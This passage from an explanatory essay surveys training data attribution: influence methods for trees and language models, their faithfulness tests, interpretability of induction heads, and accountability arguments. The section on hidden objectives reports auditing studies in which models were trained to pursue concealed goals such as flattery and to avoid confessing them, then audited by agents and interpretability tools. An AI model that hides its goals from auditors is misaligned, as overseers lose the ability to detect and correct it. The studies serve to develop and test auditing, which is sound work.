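All of this requires a development record with the starting state, the batches and the settings. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2025), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, consider the case where only the finished network is available. They redefine the task as measuring how sensitive the network is to each example, and propose doing this by training it further. The results can be useful to an investigator, but they show how the model reacts now, which may differ from the example's effect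 during the original training.

### Boosted trees

Trees have no gradient between a training example and a split. *Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees* (2018) observes that when a training set changes slightly, a tree's structure either stays the same or changes abruptly, while the values in its leaves (its final groups) change more smoothly. It therefore keeps the structure fixed and recalculates only the leaf values. In *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) compared eight methods, and all those designed for trees also assume that the structure stays fixed.

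| Method | What it does | Can the splits change? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Retrains without the example | Yes |
| SubSample | Trains 4,000 models on random subsets of 70 per cent | Yes |
| LeafRefit | Recalculates all leaf values without the example | No |
| LeafInfluence | Estimates that recalculation with derivatives | No |
| LeafInfSP | Does the same, but only for leaves that contain the example | No |
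| BoostIn | Applies TracIn, with one term per tree | No |
| TREX | Fits a simpler model that compares cases by the leaves they share | No |
| TreeSim | Uses shared leaves alone | No |

With the loan tree's cut-off held at 26, removing the borrower on 12 leaves the applicant's estimate at 0.83, because that borrower is in the other group. LeafRefit therefore gives that borrower a score of zero. It gives the borrower on 28 a score of −0.03, but the true influence is −0.83. LeafRefit's scores are exactly right for the five borrowers whose removal does not change the approval, and wrong for all five whose removal reverses it.

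If a boosted model's splits are held fixed, its leaf values can be traced exactly to the training cases. In the two-tree hospital model, the prediction for the 50-year-old is one third of the 30-year-old's stay plus two thirds of the 50-year-old's own, or 2/3 + 8/3 = 3.33 days. The 30-year-old's stay also affects the prediction for the 70-year-old, with a weight of −1/6, because of the second tree's correction. *AXIL* (2023) is a method for computing exact weights for training cases in boosted models. But such weights apply only while the splits stay the same. If the 30-year-old had stayed 12 days instead of 2, the first tree would have split at age 40 instead of 60, and the weights do not account for that change.

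A fixed-structure method could estimate how the 52 people under 27 affected the leaf values in Rotterdam's 500 trees, if someone supplied the missing labels. It could not show why the trees split on age where they did.

Brophy and colleagues tested the methods on 22 data sets by removing the examples each method ranked highest and retraining. BoostIn did at least as well as LeafInfluence and was more than 10,000 times faster. LeafInfluence was slower than retraining from scratch. Leave-one-out reliably found the single most influential example but was poor at finding an influential set, and its scores correlated very little with those of any other method. Removing one or a few examples often changed the structure of the trees, and such changes need not add up when the analyst removes many examples, as with the borrowers on 12 and 48. A method that ignores structure can therefore give a better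 list of influential examples, but it leaves out the part of the history that explains a rule's threshold.

### Tests against real removal

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how well trajectory methods predict the effect of removing one example from just one training step. They removed the example, continued the run from there, and recorded the change in the final model's error on other examples. They found that existing formulas assumed plain gradient descent, whereas developers usually train with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales every step. Under AdamW, an example also affects later steps through those averages, so they derived a formula that accounts for this. The last two columns give rank correlations between the predicted and measured effects.

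| Model and data | Learning rate | Formula for plain descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Same | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| Same | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Same | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The correct formula helped in every setting but was almost useless in the first setting. Most of the remaining error came from treating each update as linear. That error grows with step size and accumulates over the steps after an example is used, so the effects of examples used early in a long run are the hardest to estimate. Rounding and other hardware effects contributed little.

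In their paper on *dattri-LLM*, a software library for attribution, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the AdamW formula with MAGIC on GPT-2. They removed each of 50 training sequences in turn, replayed the training, and measured the change in error on 64 other texts. The correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.845 for the AdamW formula and 0.833 for MAGIC, which also took longer. But the training run had only 16 updates, using 512 short sequences in batches of 32. Given what Deng and colleagues found about long runs, these figures can't be carried over to a large model trained for months.

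An investigator may care more about a model's behaviour than about small changes in its error. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied whether language models decline to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to score the fine-tuning examples of four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. One example scored as encouraging this behaviour was a refusal to give a social security number for Alice from Wonderland. They then took the 2.5 per cent of examples at either end of the ranking, deleted them or doubled their weight, and retrained each model from the same starting point with the data in the same order.

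If the scores were right, deleting the examples that supposedly discouraged refusals should have produced more refusals, and doubling their weight should have produced fewer. The effects were unstable and sometimes the opposite of what the scores predicted, and trying other weights did not help. The models refused more often when the researchers kept the questions but replaced the answers with refusals, and less often when the new answers encouraged responding. Rewriting high-scoring examples had a larger effect than rewriting random ones.

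So the scores did pick out examples that can change the behaviour. But rewriting answers also teaches the model something new, so it can't show what the original answers contributed. Deleting examples tests this more directly, and the scores failed that test. This does not contradict the high correlations for MAGIC, because Luo and colleagues used an approximate Hessian, removed examples with extreme scores instead of random ones, and counted refusals instead of measuring error.

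The effect of removing training data also depends on whether whole documents or individual tokens are targeted. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to make a small language model less toxic. Removing the 10 per cent of documents with the highest influence scores lowered toxicity by at most 10 per cent. Removing half the documents lowered it by 33 per cent but made the model 21 per cent worse at predicting text. When the researchers suppressed the influence of about 2 per cent of the tokens, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level. Removing documents worked less well partly because whole-document scores mixed toxic passages with common words and odd tokens in harmless text. Matlin and colleagues argue that removing a document, reweighting it and replacing the mix of data are separate experiments,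 and that an estimate for one does not justify a claim about another.

### Disagreement among methods

If several methods produced the same ranking, an investigator might trust it without retraining. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) tests whether 12 methods agree. The methods fall into four families, which compare gradients, the model's internal states, the meaning of texts, or their wording. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven models on five tasks each and scored 1,000 random documents for each combination of model and task.

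One method's scores often predicted well which of two documents another method would rank higher, but only when both methods belonged to the same family. Only these predictions were consistently more than 75 per cent accurate, where guessing gives 50. Between families, accuracy exceeded 65 per cent only when a method based on wording was paired with one based on meaning. Rankings from gradients and from meaning were almost unrelated over the full set of documents. The pattern was much the same for every model, so it probably reflects the methods' different ideas of influence more than it reflects noise.

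Schoenegger and Roth did not test which method was right, but they warn that someone acting in bad faith could try several and report whichever supports the desired claim. A company in a copyright dispute might prefer a method that gives the plaintiff's work a low score, much as a lender could search for an extracted rule list that does not mention postcode.

### Plain text search as a rival

One of the strongest competitors is BM25, a formula from the 1990s that search engines use to rank documents by the words they share with a query. It uses no information about the model. In some earlier benchmarks it beat gradient methods at finding the documents that taught a model a fact, and in others it lost. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that these benchmarks differed in so many ways that nobody could tell why their results conflicted.

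The researchers built a test in which they could change one property at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model, on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. Because the facts exist nowhere else, the researchers know which documents the model learned them from. When N documents were behind a correct answer, they measured the share of those documents that appeared in each method's top N.

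TRAK found about 90 per cent with one document per fact, but less than 10 per cent with fifty. EK-FAC fell from 70 per cent to 45 per cent. When the researchers added irrelevant documents phrased like the test questions, TRAK found almost nothing. BM25 did well throughout, partly because the invented functions had distinctive names.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the way gradient methods score a document. They average over all its tokens, though only a few carry the fact. They also use the standard training error, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Its gradient shrinks as the model becomes confident:

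gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log(p / (1 − p))

When a model assigns probability p = 0.99 to the token that states a well-learned fact, that token counts for a hundredth of what it would if the error were the *negative log-odds*. In one setting, a simple gradient method found 1 per cent of the right documents. Switching to log-odds raised that to 35 per cent, and also keeping only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised it to 100 per cent.

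They also tested the new error measure by retraining on an existing benchmark of real facts. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest lowered the retrained model's accuracy by 8 per cent with the old measure and by 40 per cent with the new one. This is good evidence that the documents mattered as a group, but it doesn't show the effect of any one document. The new measure is also too recent for other researchers to have tested it on much else.

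### What OLMoTrace finds

The Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace in 2025 for its OLMo language models, whose training data is public. A user selects a model's answer, and within seconds the program highlights passages that appear word for word in the training data and lists documents containing them. The program only matches text. It does not examine the model's parameters or estimate how the answer would differ if a document had been left out of training.

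A match proves that the words were in the training data, which can settle a dispute over whether a developer used a particular text. It is weaker evidence of where an answer came from. If an answer includes "the capital of France is Paris", the program may find the phrase in thousands of documents, but the model would probably produce it without any one of them, or even if the exact phrase appeared in none. Matlin and colleagues distinguish *corroborative attribution*, which finds sources that support an output, from *contributive attribution*, which determines how training data shaped the model's behaviour. OLMoTrace provides corroborative attribution.

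Text matching can also miss a cause, as it would miss the number sequences that passed on a preference for wolves. Matlin and colleagues cite work in which documents influenced a factual answer without stating the fact, by supplying general patterns such as which kinds of names go with which kinds of relation.

A match can suggest that a document caused an answer. To test this, a researcher would remove the document and every paraphrase she can find, retrain, and ask the question again several times with different seeds.

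## Can interpretability show why an internal mechanism formed?

Researchers can calculate an influence score for a mechanism inside a network as well as for one of its answers. For the loan tree, this would mean finding which borrowers made the cut-off 26, regardless of who applies for a loan. A neural network has no written cut-offs, so researchers first have to find a mechanism to score. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* look for mechanisms by trying to reconstruct the computations inside trained networks.

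### Features and circuits

In mechanistic interpretability, a *feature* is a pattern of activity inside the network that corresponds to a property of the input, such as being in French. This differs from a feature in a loan data set, which is a column such as income. A *circuit* is a group of components that use features to carry out a task. Features and circuits are the closest things a network has to the conditions and rules of a decision tree.

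The best-studied example is the *induction head*, which helps language models continue repeated text. It is a kind of *attention head*, a component that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. Suppose a news story mentions Marguerite Duval and later gets to the word "Marguerite" again. Two heads work in sequence:

1. A *previous-token head*, in an early layer, has marked each word with the one before it, so "Duval" carries the mark "after Marguerite".
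2. An induction head, in a later layer, finds the word with that mark and raises the probability that "Duval" comes next.

The induction head's behavior can be written as the rule "if the current word has appeared before, predict the word that followed it". Researchers can test this description by switching the head off. They give the model a random sequence such as A B C, then some filler, then A B, and measure how far the model's score for C falls without the head. A large fall is good evidence that the finished network relies on the head, but it doesn't show why training produced the head. Likewise, reading "income > 26" in the loan tree doesn't show why training produced that condition.

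A description of a network can also be less certain than a written rule. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites problems with sparse autoencoders, programs that researchers often use to extract features. Two runs on the same network can find different features if they start from different random numbers. The programs also find plausible features in untrained networks, where the features can't reflect anything learned in training.

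### The case for studying development

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, objected in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) to explaining networks only from their final state. She compares this to explaining an animal's traits without considering evolution. Europeans once believed that a bird feeding a cuckoo chick was being hospitable to an honoured guest. Saphra writes that it would have been hard to recognise the host bird as a dupe without considering how the cuckoo's role evolved.

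Parts of a network may be *vestigial*, like the human tailbone, having lost a function they had early in training. Some image classifiers contain neurons that respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra says that networks perform better if researchers prevent these neurons from forming, although a researcher who saw how they respond might reasonably conclude that the network needs them to recognise cats. Biderman and colleagues cite work that identified the neurons as leftovers from early training.

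Saphra argues that switching off a neuron in the finished network can also mislead. The neuron may interact strongly with the rest of the network, so the resulting damage may have little to do with the neuron's supposed function.

She also describes a case from her own research, in which she and her co-authors trained text classifiers many times with different random seeds. The results fell into clusters that handled new data differently. Training might have trapped the classifiers in different solutions, or one cluster might have consisted of classifiers that were training more slowly and would eventually join the other. The finished models were consistent with both explanations. In the checkpoints, the researchers saw that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it over time, although some other models moved to the better cluster.

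Saphra proposes that anyone who analyses a finished model should repeat the analysis on several earlier checkpoints. She accepts that some claims don't need this, such as claims about which neurons respond to which inputs, and that causal claims need interventions as well as observation.

Biderman, Saphra and colleagues extend the argument to AI research in general. They say that most mechanistic interpretability research describes what a model computes, often at a single checkpoint of a single model, but does not investigate why the computation developed. They cite a study that followed circuits across checkpoints and model sizes and found that the overall mechanisms persisted while the neurons involved changed considerably. A claim about what a particular neuron does may therefore no longer be true at the next checkpoint.

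Biderman and colleagues would judge progress by whether researchers can predict a property of a model before training ends, redirect training when it is going wrong, and eventually design training to produce the properties they want. Developers can already predict a model's overall error fairly accurately from its size and the amount of computation used to train it. Biderman and colleagues add that prediction alone is not understanding, since a curve fitted to past runs may predict the next run without explaining it.

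Some engineers say AI needs no such theory as long as systems keep improving, and some sceptics think training is too complex and random for one. Safety researchers often regard fixes after training as more urgent. Biderman and colleagues answer that thermodynamics and genetics deal successfully with random processes, and that fixes after training offer no way to prevent the same failures from recurring. The partial theories they can cite cover overall error, memorisation and the order in which networks learn simple patterns, but none yet explains why a particular model developed a particular harmful behaviour.

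### Following a mechanism across checkpoints

To follow a mechanism through training, a researcher has to recognise it after the network's weights have changed. A feature extractor built for one checkpoint works badly on another. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses *crosscoders*, which build one shared list of features for several checkpoints. A crosscoder learns separate weights for translating each checkpoint's activity into the list and back, and a penalty keeps the number of active features small. Researchers can then compare how strongly each feature contributes at each checkpoint. If a feature's strength is 0.1 early in training and 0.9 at the end, it probably formed in between.

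*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, reports that such comparisons show features forming in a fairly consistent order. Features for individual tokens and surface patterns form first, and more abstract ones follow. Models learn grammar early and quickly, but accumulate factual knowledge slowly. Runs with different random seeds usually follow similar timetables, though some differ substantially.

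A mechanism can begin to form long before anyone sees its effects. In *grokking*, a small network learns a task such as clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2. It soon answers every sum in its training set correctly but fails on new ones for a long time, then suddenly gets those right too. Researchers worked out the finished network's method, which uses trigonometry, and measured how much of it was present at earlier checkpoints. The method had grown gradually while results on new sums stayed flat. Those results jumped when the method became stronger than the memorised answers and the network lost them.

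Induction heads form within a short period. In the models Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022, the heads appeared between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, according to Barez and colleagues. Over the same period, the models became much better at *in-context learning*, the ability to use earlier text to predict what comes next. The curve of overall error showed only a small bump.

The timing suggests that the heads caused the improvement, but something else could have caused both. Olsson and colleagues tested this by changing the network's design so that an induction head could get information about the preceding token without a separate previous-token head. Single-layer models then acquired this kind of in-context learning, which they otherwise never do, and deeper models acquired it sooner. The experiment also identifies one reason the heads form when they do, which is that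 the mechanism normally needs two heads in sequence. This requirement comes from the architecture, so an investigator who searched only the training data would miss it.

Other experiments vary the training data. In tests on artificial sequences, in-context learning emerged only if the same items appeared in bursts and many classes were rare. It could also disappear later while the training error was still falling, so an investigator with only the final network might not know it had ever existed.

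Researchers can also start several runs from one checkpoint and change a single factor in each. Some have found that poor data causes permanent deficits when used early in training but not when used later. The effect of an example can therefore depend on when the model trains on it, as with the two-day patient whose influence changed sign during training.

Barez and colleagues consider controlled changes to the training data the strongest evidence of where a capability comes from, but note that cost makes such changes rare at realistic scale. In one exception, researchers trained three 6.9-billion-parameter models on differently filtered data. Filtering out texts related to biological weapons kept the models from acquiring the targeted knowledge. This traces the knowledge to a body of texts, but not to any one document or to a circuit.

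Nearly all the evidence that internal changes come before changes in behaviour is retrospective. Researchers analyse a completed mechanism and then look for earlier signs of it in saved checkpoints. They can only look for signs of mechanisms they already understand, and a sign that seems obvious afterwards might not have been enough to predict the mechanism.

### From a mechanism to training examples

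Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, combine interpretability with influence scores. Their method has three steps:

1. Choose a unit, such as one attention head, and identify the weights that belong to it.
2. Define a *probe*, a number that measures how well the unit does its job. For an induction head, they use artificial sequences in which a random block of tokens repeats, and add up how strongly the head's own output favours the correct next token.
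3. Estimate how giving each training example slightly more weight would change the probe, counting only the effect on the unit's own weights.

The calculation is the usual influence formula with the probe f in place of the model's answer:

influence of example z on the unit = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The two gradients and the Hessian H cover only the unit's weights. Chen and colleagues approximate H with EK-FAC. A positive score means giving the example more weight in training should strengthen the unit.

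For example, suppose a unit has two weights, the probe's gradient is (2, 1), and H is diagonal with entries 1 and 2.

| Training example | Gradient of its error for the two weights | Influence on the unit |
|---|---|---|
| A | (−3, 0) | +6 |
| B | (1, 4) | −4 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 |

A strengthens the unit and B weakens it. C scores zero even if it greatly changes other parts of the network that the unit depends on. For instance, an example that improves only the previous-token head scores zero for the induction head, even if it helps that head indirectly. Chen and colleagues chose this restriction because, they say, they could not tell which head an example had affected if they added up influence along the whole path.

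The restriction also saves computation. Tracing one head took 11.6 hours of processor time for a model with 14 million parameters and 384 hours for one with 7 billion, about 33 times as long for 500 times as many parameters. Even so, scoring the whole training set would have taken too long, so the researchers scored every example from the part of training in which the head emerged. For the smallest model, these were the 1,024,000 examples in steps 1,000 to 1,999.

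The examples with the highest scores for induction heads were extremely repetitive. They included XML files, LaTeX documents, database rows and a nonsense string that repeats "Aczg". This makes sense for a mechanism that copies repeated text, but it doesn't prove that these examples caused the heads to form.

### What happened when the examples changed

To find out, Chen and colleagues retrained four models from the Pythia family, with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. Pythia's training data and settings are public. They kept the original data order, settings and random seeds, and changed only how training used the selected examples. In one set of runs, they blocked the network from learning from the highest-scoring examples. In another, they inserted extra copies of those examples. The paper reports that at most 10 per cent of examples were selected, though the settings for one test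 work out at about 12 per cent.

Blocking the selected examples delayed or weakened the heads' emergence, and repeating them sped it up. Blocking or repeating the same number of random examples had almost no effect. The results were similar for induction heads and previous-token heads, and for all four model sizes. Because the retraining changed only the selected examples, the results are causal evidence about training.

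Chen and colleagues tested whether their method did more than find repetition, which a text search could do with less computation. They compared their selection with other examples that contained the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens and were similar in subject and complexity. The examples with high influence scores still had the largest effect. A simpler probe, which measured only whether the head attended to the right place and ignored what it copied, selected less effective examples. Which data a researcher identifies as having built the head therefore depends partly on how the researcher defines the head's function.

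Luo and colleagues did not have similar success when they deleted examples to change how often whole models refused questions. Chen and colleagues measured a simpler behaviour, copying, in one component.

### Pace and origin

The induction heads eventually reached similar strength in all the runs, with or without the selected examples. In the smallest model, they still grew noticeably when the researchers blocked a random 95 per cent of the examples while the heads were emerging. Chen and colleagues call the selected examples necessary for the circuit's development, but these results show only that the circuit needed them to develop as fast as it did.

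The highest-scoring tenth of the examples accounted for at most half of the total influence. The influential examples were also spread evenly over the period studied, with no cluster just before the heads appeared. High-scoring examples from earlier or later in training also worked when the researchers used them in steps 1,400 to 1,500. Chen and colleagues conclude that the network builds up the mechanism steadily from repetition throughout its data, and that the sudden jump comes after enough training, whichever examples arrive at that point.

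A mechanism like this may not originate in any small set of documents. Removing any one XML file would probably change almost nothing, just as removing one of fifty documents that teach a model the same fact would change little. A better explanation would cite repetition across the whole data set, training that rewards predicting the next token correctly, and an architecture in which two heads can work in sequence. To test whether the mechanism needs repetition to form, researchers would have to remove it from all the training data, which would be difficult because ordinary prose also repeats names and phrases.

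An experiment with artificial data supports this kind of explanation. Chen and colleagues had another language model extract about 900 patterns from the 14-million-parameter model's top examples and write programs to generate new text with the same structure. Adding this text raised the induction scores of all four models by 10 to 16 per cent at the end of the period studied. The largest model's score rose from 0.508 to 0.558, but only to 0.521 when the patterns came from its own top examples. The structure of the examples evidently mattered more than the particular documents.

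In-context learning also improved when Chen and colleagues strengthened induction heads and got worse when they suppressed the heads. They call this direct causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning, but acknowledge that hidden factors might affect both. For instance, repetitive text could strengthen the heads and separately improve in-context learning.

The evidence is weaker for models of a more practical size. Chen and colleagues computed scores for two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but did not retrain either. The highest-scoring examples included alphabetical word lists, episode lists and tables of monthly figures. These are plausible examples for induction heads, but any method that favoured repetitive text would also produce plausible examples. Only retraining could show whether they affected the heads' development.

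Larger models may also be harder to explain one head at a time. When the data changed, induction heads in the 14-million-parameter model kept their role, but in the 160-million-parameter model some heads weakened sharply while others grew stronger, as if copying had shifted between them. If so, explaining how one head formed would not fully explain the copying mechanism.

The method also requires a probe, so researchers must already know what a unit does before they can trace its origin. That is easy for copying but would be much harder for a tendency to flatter users or to refuse certain loans. Beyond attention heads, Chen and colleagues offer only preliminary cases, such as a feature for mathematical notation whose top examples contain LaTeX.

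### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025 researchers at the AI developer Anthropic gave a language model a hidden goal and trained it to keep the goal secret, then challenged teams of researchers to find it. The advantage of such an *auditing game* is that its designers know the right answer. But people can't play again once they know it too, so it is hard to measure how much each tool contributed.

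Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes a version in which an AI agent replaced the human teams. The agent could chat with the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the hidden goal in 13 per cent of attempts, and often failed because it held on to an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

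Interpretability and searching the training data by meaning were both crucial to winning the game. In one example, the agent used interpretability tools to hypothesise that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this with further checks. A data search can find training documents related to a suspected behaviour. Neither tool establishes that particular documents caused the behaviour, but in this game the researchers already knew how they had trained the model to behave this way. They caution that planted behaviours may not resemble those that arise by accident, and that they used the same game to develop and test the agent.

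A larger set of games followed in March 2026. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, in 56 models. They taught each behaviour through either conversations or artificial documents, then used one of two methods to discourage the model from confessing, which gave four versions of each behaviour. An agent that could only chat found the behaviour about 37 per cent of the time. The best tools raised this to over 50 per cent by having a second model write varied prompts, without access to the tested model's internals.

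Interpretability tools had mixed results. One tool, which answers questions about a network's internal activity, raised the success rate from 0 to 88 per cent for one group of models that opposed AI regulation, but interpretability tools helped mainly with the easier models. None of the tools Sheshadri and colleagues list searches the training data, so the study doesn't show whether such a search would have helped as much as it did in the earlier game.

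The agent detected behaviours taught through artificial documents much more easily than the same behaviours taught through conversations. Some models' outputs also revealed parts of their training history. One model praised Anthropic researchers excessively but treated everyone else normally, so ordinary questions did not reveal the behaviour. When the agent asked it to write messages as a user might, it wrote messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training conversations had included such users. These messages revealed both what triggered the behaviour and what kind of user appeared in the training data.

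Access to a model's internals does not guarantee better predictions of its behaviour. In CHIVE, a 2026 project published by Anthropic, agents tried to predict how changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's internal activity did no better than those that read only the transcript.

Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself may be more promising. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* subtracts a model's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterwards and keeps only the strongest direction of change. It reports that the effects of fine-tuning on behaviour are concentrated in that direction, which helps to isolate a planted behaviour. The method shows what fine-tuning added but not which examples added it, and it requires a saved copy of the earlier version. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies that allow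 some access to a model's internals rarely provide checkpoints from its training.

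## Does accountability need the origin of a rule, or is its behaviour enough?

Explaining why training produced a particular rule takes a lot of work, and for large networks it is often impossible. Whether this is a problem for accountability depends on what people need to know to hold someone responsible. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) uses Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which one party must account for its conduct to another that can question it and impose consequences. A bank may owe such an account to a court, a regulator, its own auditors and the applicants it refuses, and they will not all ask for the same information.

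### The case for asking about origins

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) distinguishes *inscrutable* rules, which are too complicated to follow, from *nonintuitive* ones, which people may be able to read but can't make sense of. Clearer presentation helps only with inscrutability. To judge a nonintuitive rule, people need to know why the rule is what it is.

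When people can read a rule, they usually judge it by intuition. That worked for the asthma rule because doctors knew how hospitals treat asthmatics. Selbst and Barocas consider a hypothetical model that linked survival from pneumonia to skin cancer. Even an expert would have no ready explanation for the link, but it would be wrong simply to dismiss it as a quirk of the data.

People can also come up with intuitive explanations too easily. In a well-known experiment, a network told wolves from huskies by the snow in the photo backgrounds. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas both remembered the result but disagreed about which animal had been in the snow. They had to look it up, and they suspect the opposite finding would have seemed just as convincing.

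One proposal is to ask developers what they chose and why. A lender can build a model to minimise defaults, to maximise profit or to reach people whom other lenders overlook. It can refuse applicants automatically or send borderline cases to a loan officer. Most of these choices cannot be seen in the finished model.

In one of Selbst and Barocas's examples, a credit model uses social media data and refuses black applicants disproportionately often. In court, the engineer can't say why social media activity should predict repayment, only that it does. If the law accepted only intuitive links, the lender would lose. But the lender's documents might show that the team had tested the model with and without the social media data, and that including it reduced the racial gap. This would give the court a justification to consider, though Selbst and Barocas don't claim that it would settle the case.

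Cobbe and colleagues want the whole process to be open to review, an approach they base on English administrative law. A judge reviewing a public body's decision generally asks whether the body reached it properly, not whether it was right. Officials must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, and they can't delegate the decision entirely to someone else. The judge can check this without a full explanation of the official's reasoning. Similarly, a reviewer can examine which factors the designers selected, which data they used, what information went into a decision and what staff did with the output, without understanding how the model works.

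The framework covers four stages: commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. At each stage, an organisation should work out who might owe an account to whom, and keep the records the account would need. It should record what staff actually do, because this often differs from the written procedure.

These arguments mainly support keeping development records and decision logs. They require less than Kroll's standard, under which the account must explain the system's behaviour. Still, the most useful document in the social media example is the result of a small causal experiment on training that the developers ran themselves. A record of human choices would also omit the tie in the loan tree, though a reviewer could ask why nobody had checked whether the cut-off was stable.

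### The case for judging behaviour

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the same training data or the same training procedure can produce many different models. An auditor who studies either one therefore can't be sure how the model in use behaves. She needs access to the trained model itself, and Cen and Alur argue that auditors should always have at least black-box access, which doesn't require the company to reveal its code or data. The auditor can test the model before release and on cases that have not yet arisen, and can reuse the same tests after the developer redesigns it.

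Cen and Alur add that human recruiters could easily hide their prejudices from an auditor, whereas a model behaves in an audit as it would in practice. That holds only if the auditor and the public get the same model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that serve their own models and seven that host models for others. None published information that would let an outsider verify that the model in service was the one described in its safety documents. Cen and Alur leave the problem of manipulated audits to future work.

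Cen and Alur also accept that auditors can't tell from outputs what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Around 2017, one training objective for Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and Cen and Alur think an earlier audit of the training objective might have made the company reconsider. They therefore partly agree with Casper and colleagues, who call black-box access insufficient for rigorous audits. Cen and Alur call it the minimum, and would add further access where a particular audit needs it.

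A person affected by a decision may need even less. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose telling people what would have changed the result, such as a higher income. The EU Court of Justice later suggested much the same. The general form is:

*The system gave score p because the variables V had values v. If V had had values v′, and everything else had stayed the same, it would have given score p′.*

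Ideally, v′ is as close to v as possible. Several alternatives may be more useful than one, though, since some people can change jobs more easily than pay off a debt.

Wachter and colleagues base this on a point about belief. If someone would stop trusting a colleague on learning that he isn't a Capricorn, then believing he is one explains the trust, even if that is a poor reason. Likewise, a counterfactual shows what a decision depended on, but not whether that was a good basis for it.

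"Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" proposes telling people what would have had to be different for them to get a different decision. The aim is to help them understand the decision, contest it and get a better result next time. Selbst and Barocas reply that counterfactuals mostly serve the last of these purposes. They argue that teaching people to do better under the existing rules shifts responsibility for bad outcomes from the designers to the people affected. Their criticism seems right about contesting a decision. If a bank refused someone a loan because of her income, a counterfactual would expose an error in the recorded figure, but it would give her little to argue with if the figure was correct and the cut-off was unreasonable.

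Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that soldiers who use a weapon need to predict what it will do, and can often do so without knowing why. Wood compares military AI to combat dogs. An experienced handler can't read a dog's mind but knows when it will behave and when it might not. An animal psychologist may understand dogs better in general and still be worse at predicting this one. If a weapon operates with no human oversight, nobody can read its explanations during a mission. Wood thinks explanations are valuable mainly to designers and people who investigate faults.

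This argument is about explanations of a system's decisions, most of which would not show where its rules came from anyway. Wood also wants handlers and machines to train together where possible. A handler who did so would know part of the training history at first hand, so the comparison with dogs does not make that history irrelevant.

### A bad origin and a good rule

The *genetic fallacy* is the mistake of judging a claim solely by its origin. The loan tree's cut-off of 26 has a poor origin, since somebody else's software chose it by a tie-break. Suppose the bank then tests both cut-offs on 10,000 later borrowers and finds that 26 predicts repayment better. The bank now has a good reason to use 26, and the tie-break hardly matters.

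A rule with a good origin can also be unjustified. A careful committee might choose 26 on sound evidence, but then the largest local employer closes and people on 30 start defaulting. Someone may also use a sound model for a bad purpose. Selbst and Barocas describe a lender that uses accurate predictions of default to find people in neglected communities who will accept higher interest rates than their risk warrants. Anyone can see that this is predatory without examining the model.

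A rule's origin still matters as evidence about cases that nobody has tested. Rotterdam's training data included only 52 people under 27, which was a reason to distrust the model's scores for young people even before anyone measured its errors. Origins can also matter in themselves. A company that trains a model on stolen medical records wrongs the patients even if the model is excellent. If one lender includes postcode to exclude a minority and another includes it out of carelessness, their models may be identical, but the first lender is more culpable. Cen and Alur note that under much of US law, culpability depends partly on intent.

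Azarang separates a record that links things from a reason that defends them. *Provenance* concerns where something came from, and *traceability* concerns how things relate to one another. *Justifiability* concerns whether the evidence available at the time warranted releasing the system, and it is the only one of the three for which the answer can be no. Azarang sets four conditions for a release:

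- The files that people evaluated are the files they deployed.
- The model version, instructions, tools and settings are also the ones they evaluated.
- The evidence comes from that configuration and not from an earlier one.
- Someone entitled to approve the release did so, with the right scope and at the right time relative to the evidence.

If the bank can link version 1.0 of its tree to a training run, a test report and a signature, but the test report describes version 0.9, the release fails the third condition. In the system that prompted Azarang's research, the field identifying what had been tested was empty in all fourteen evidence records.

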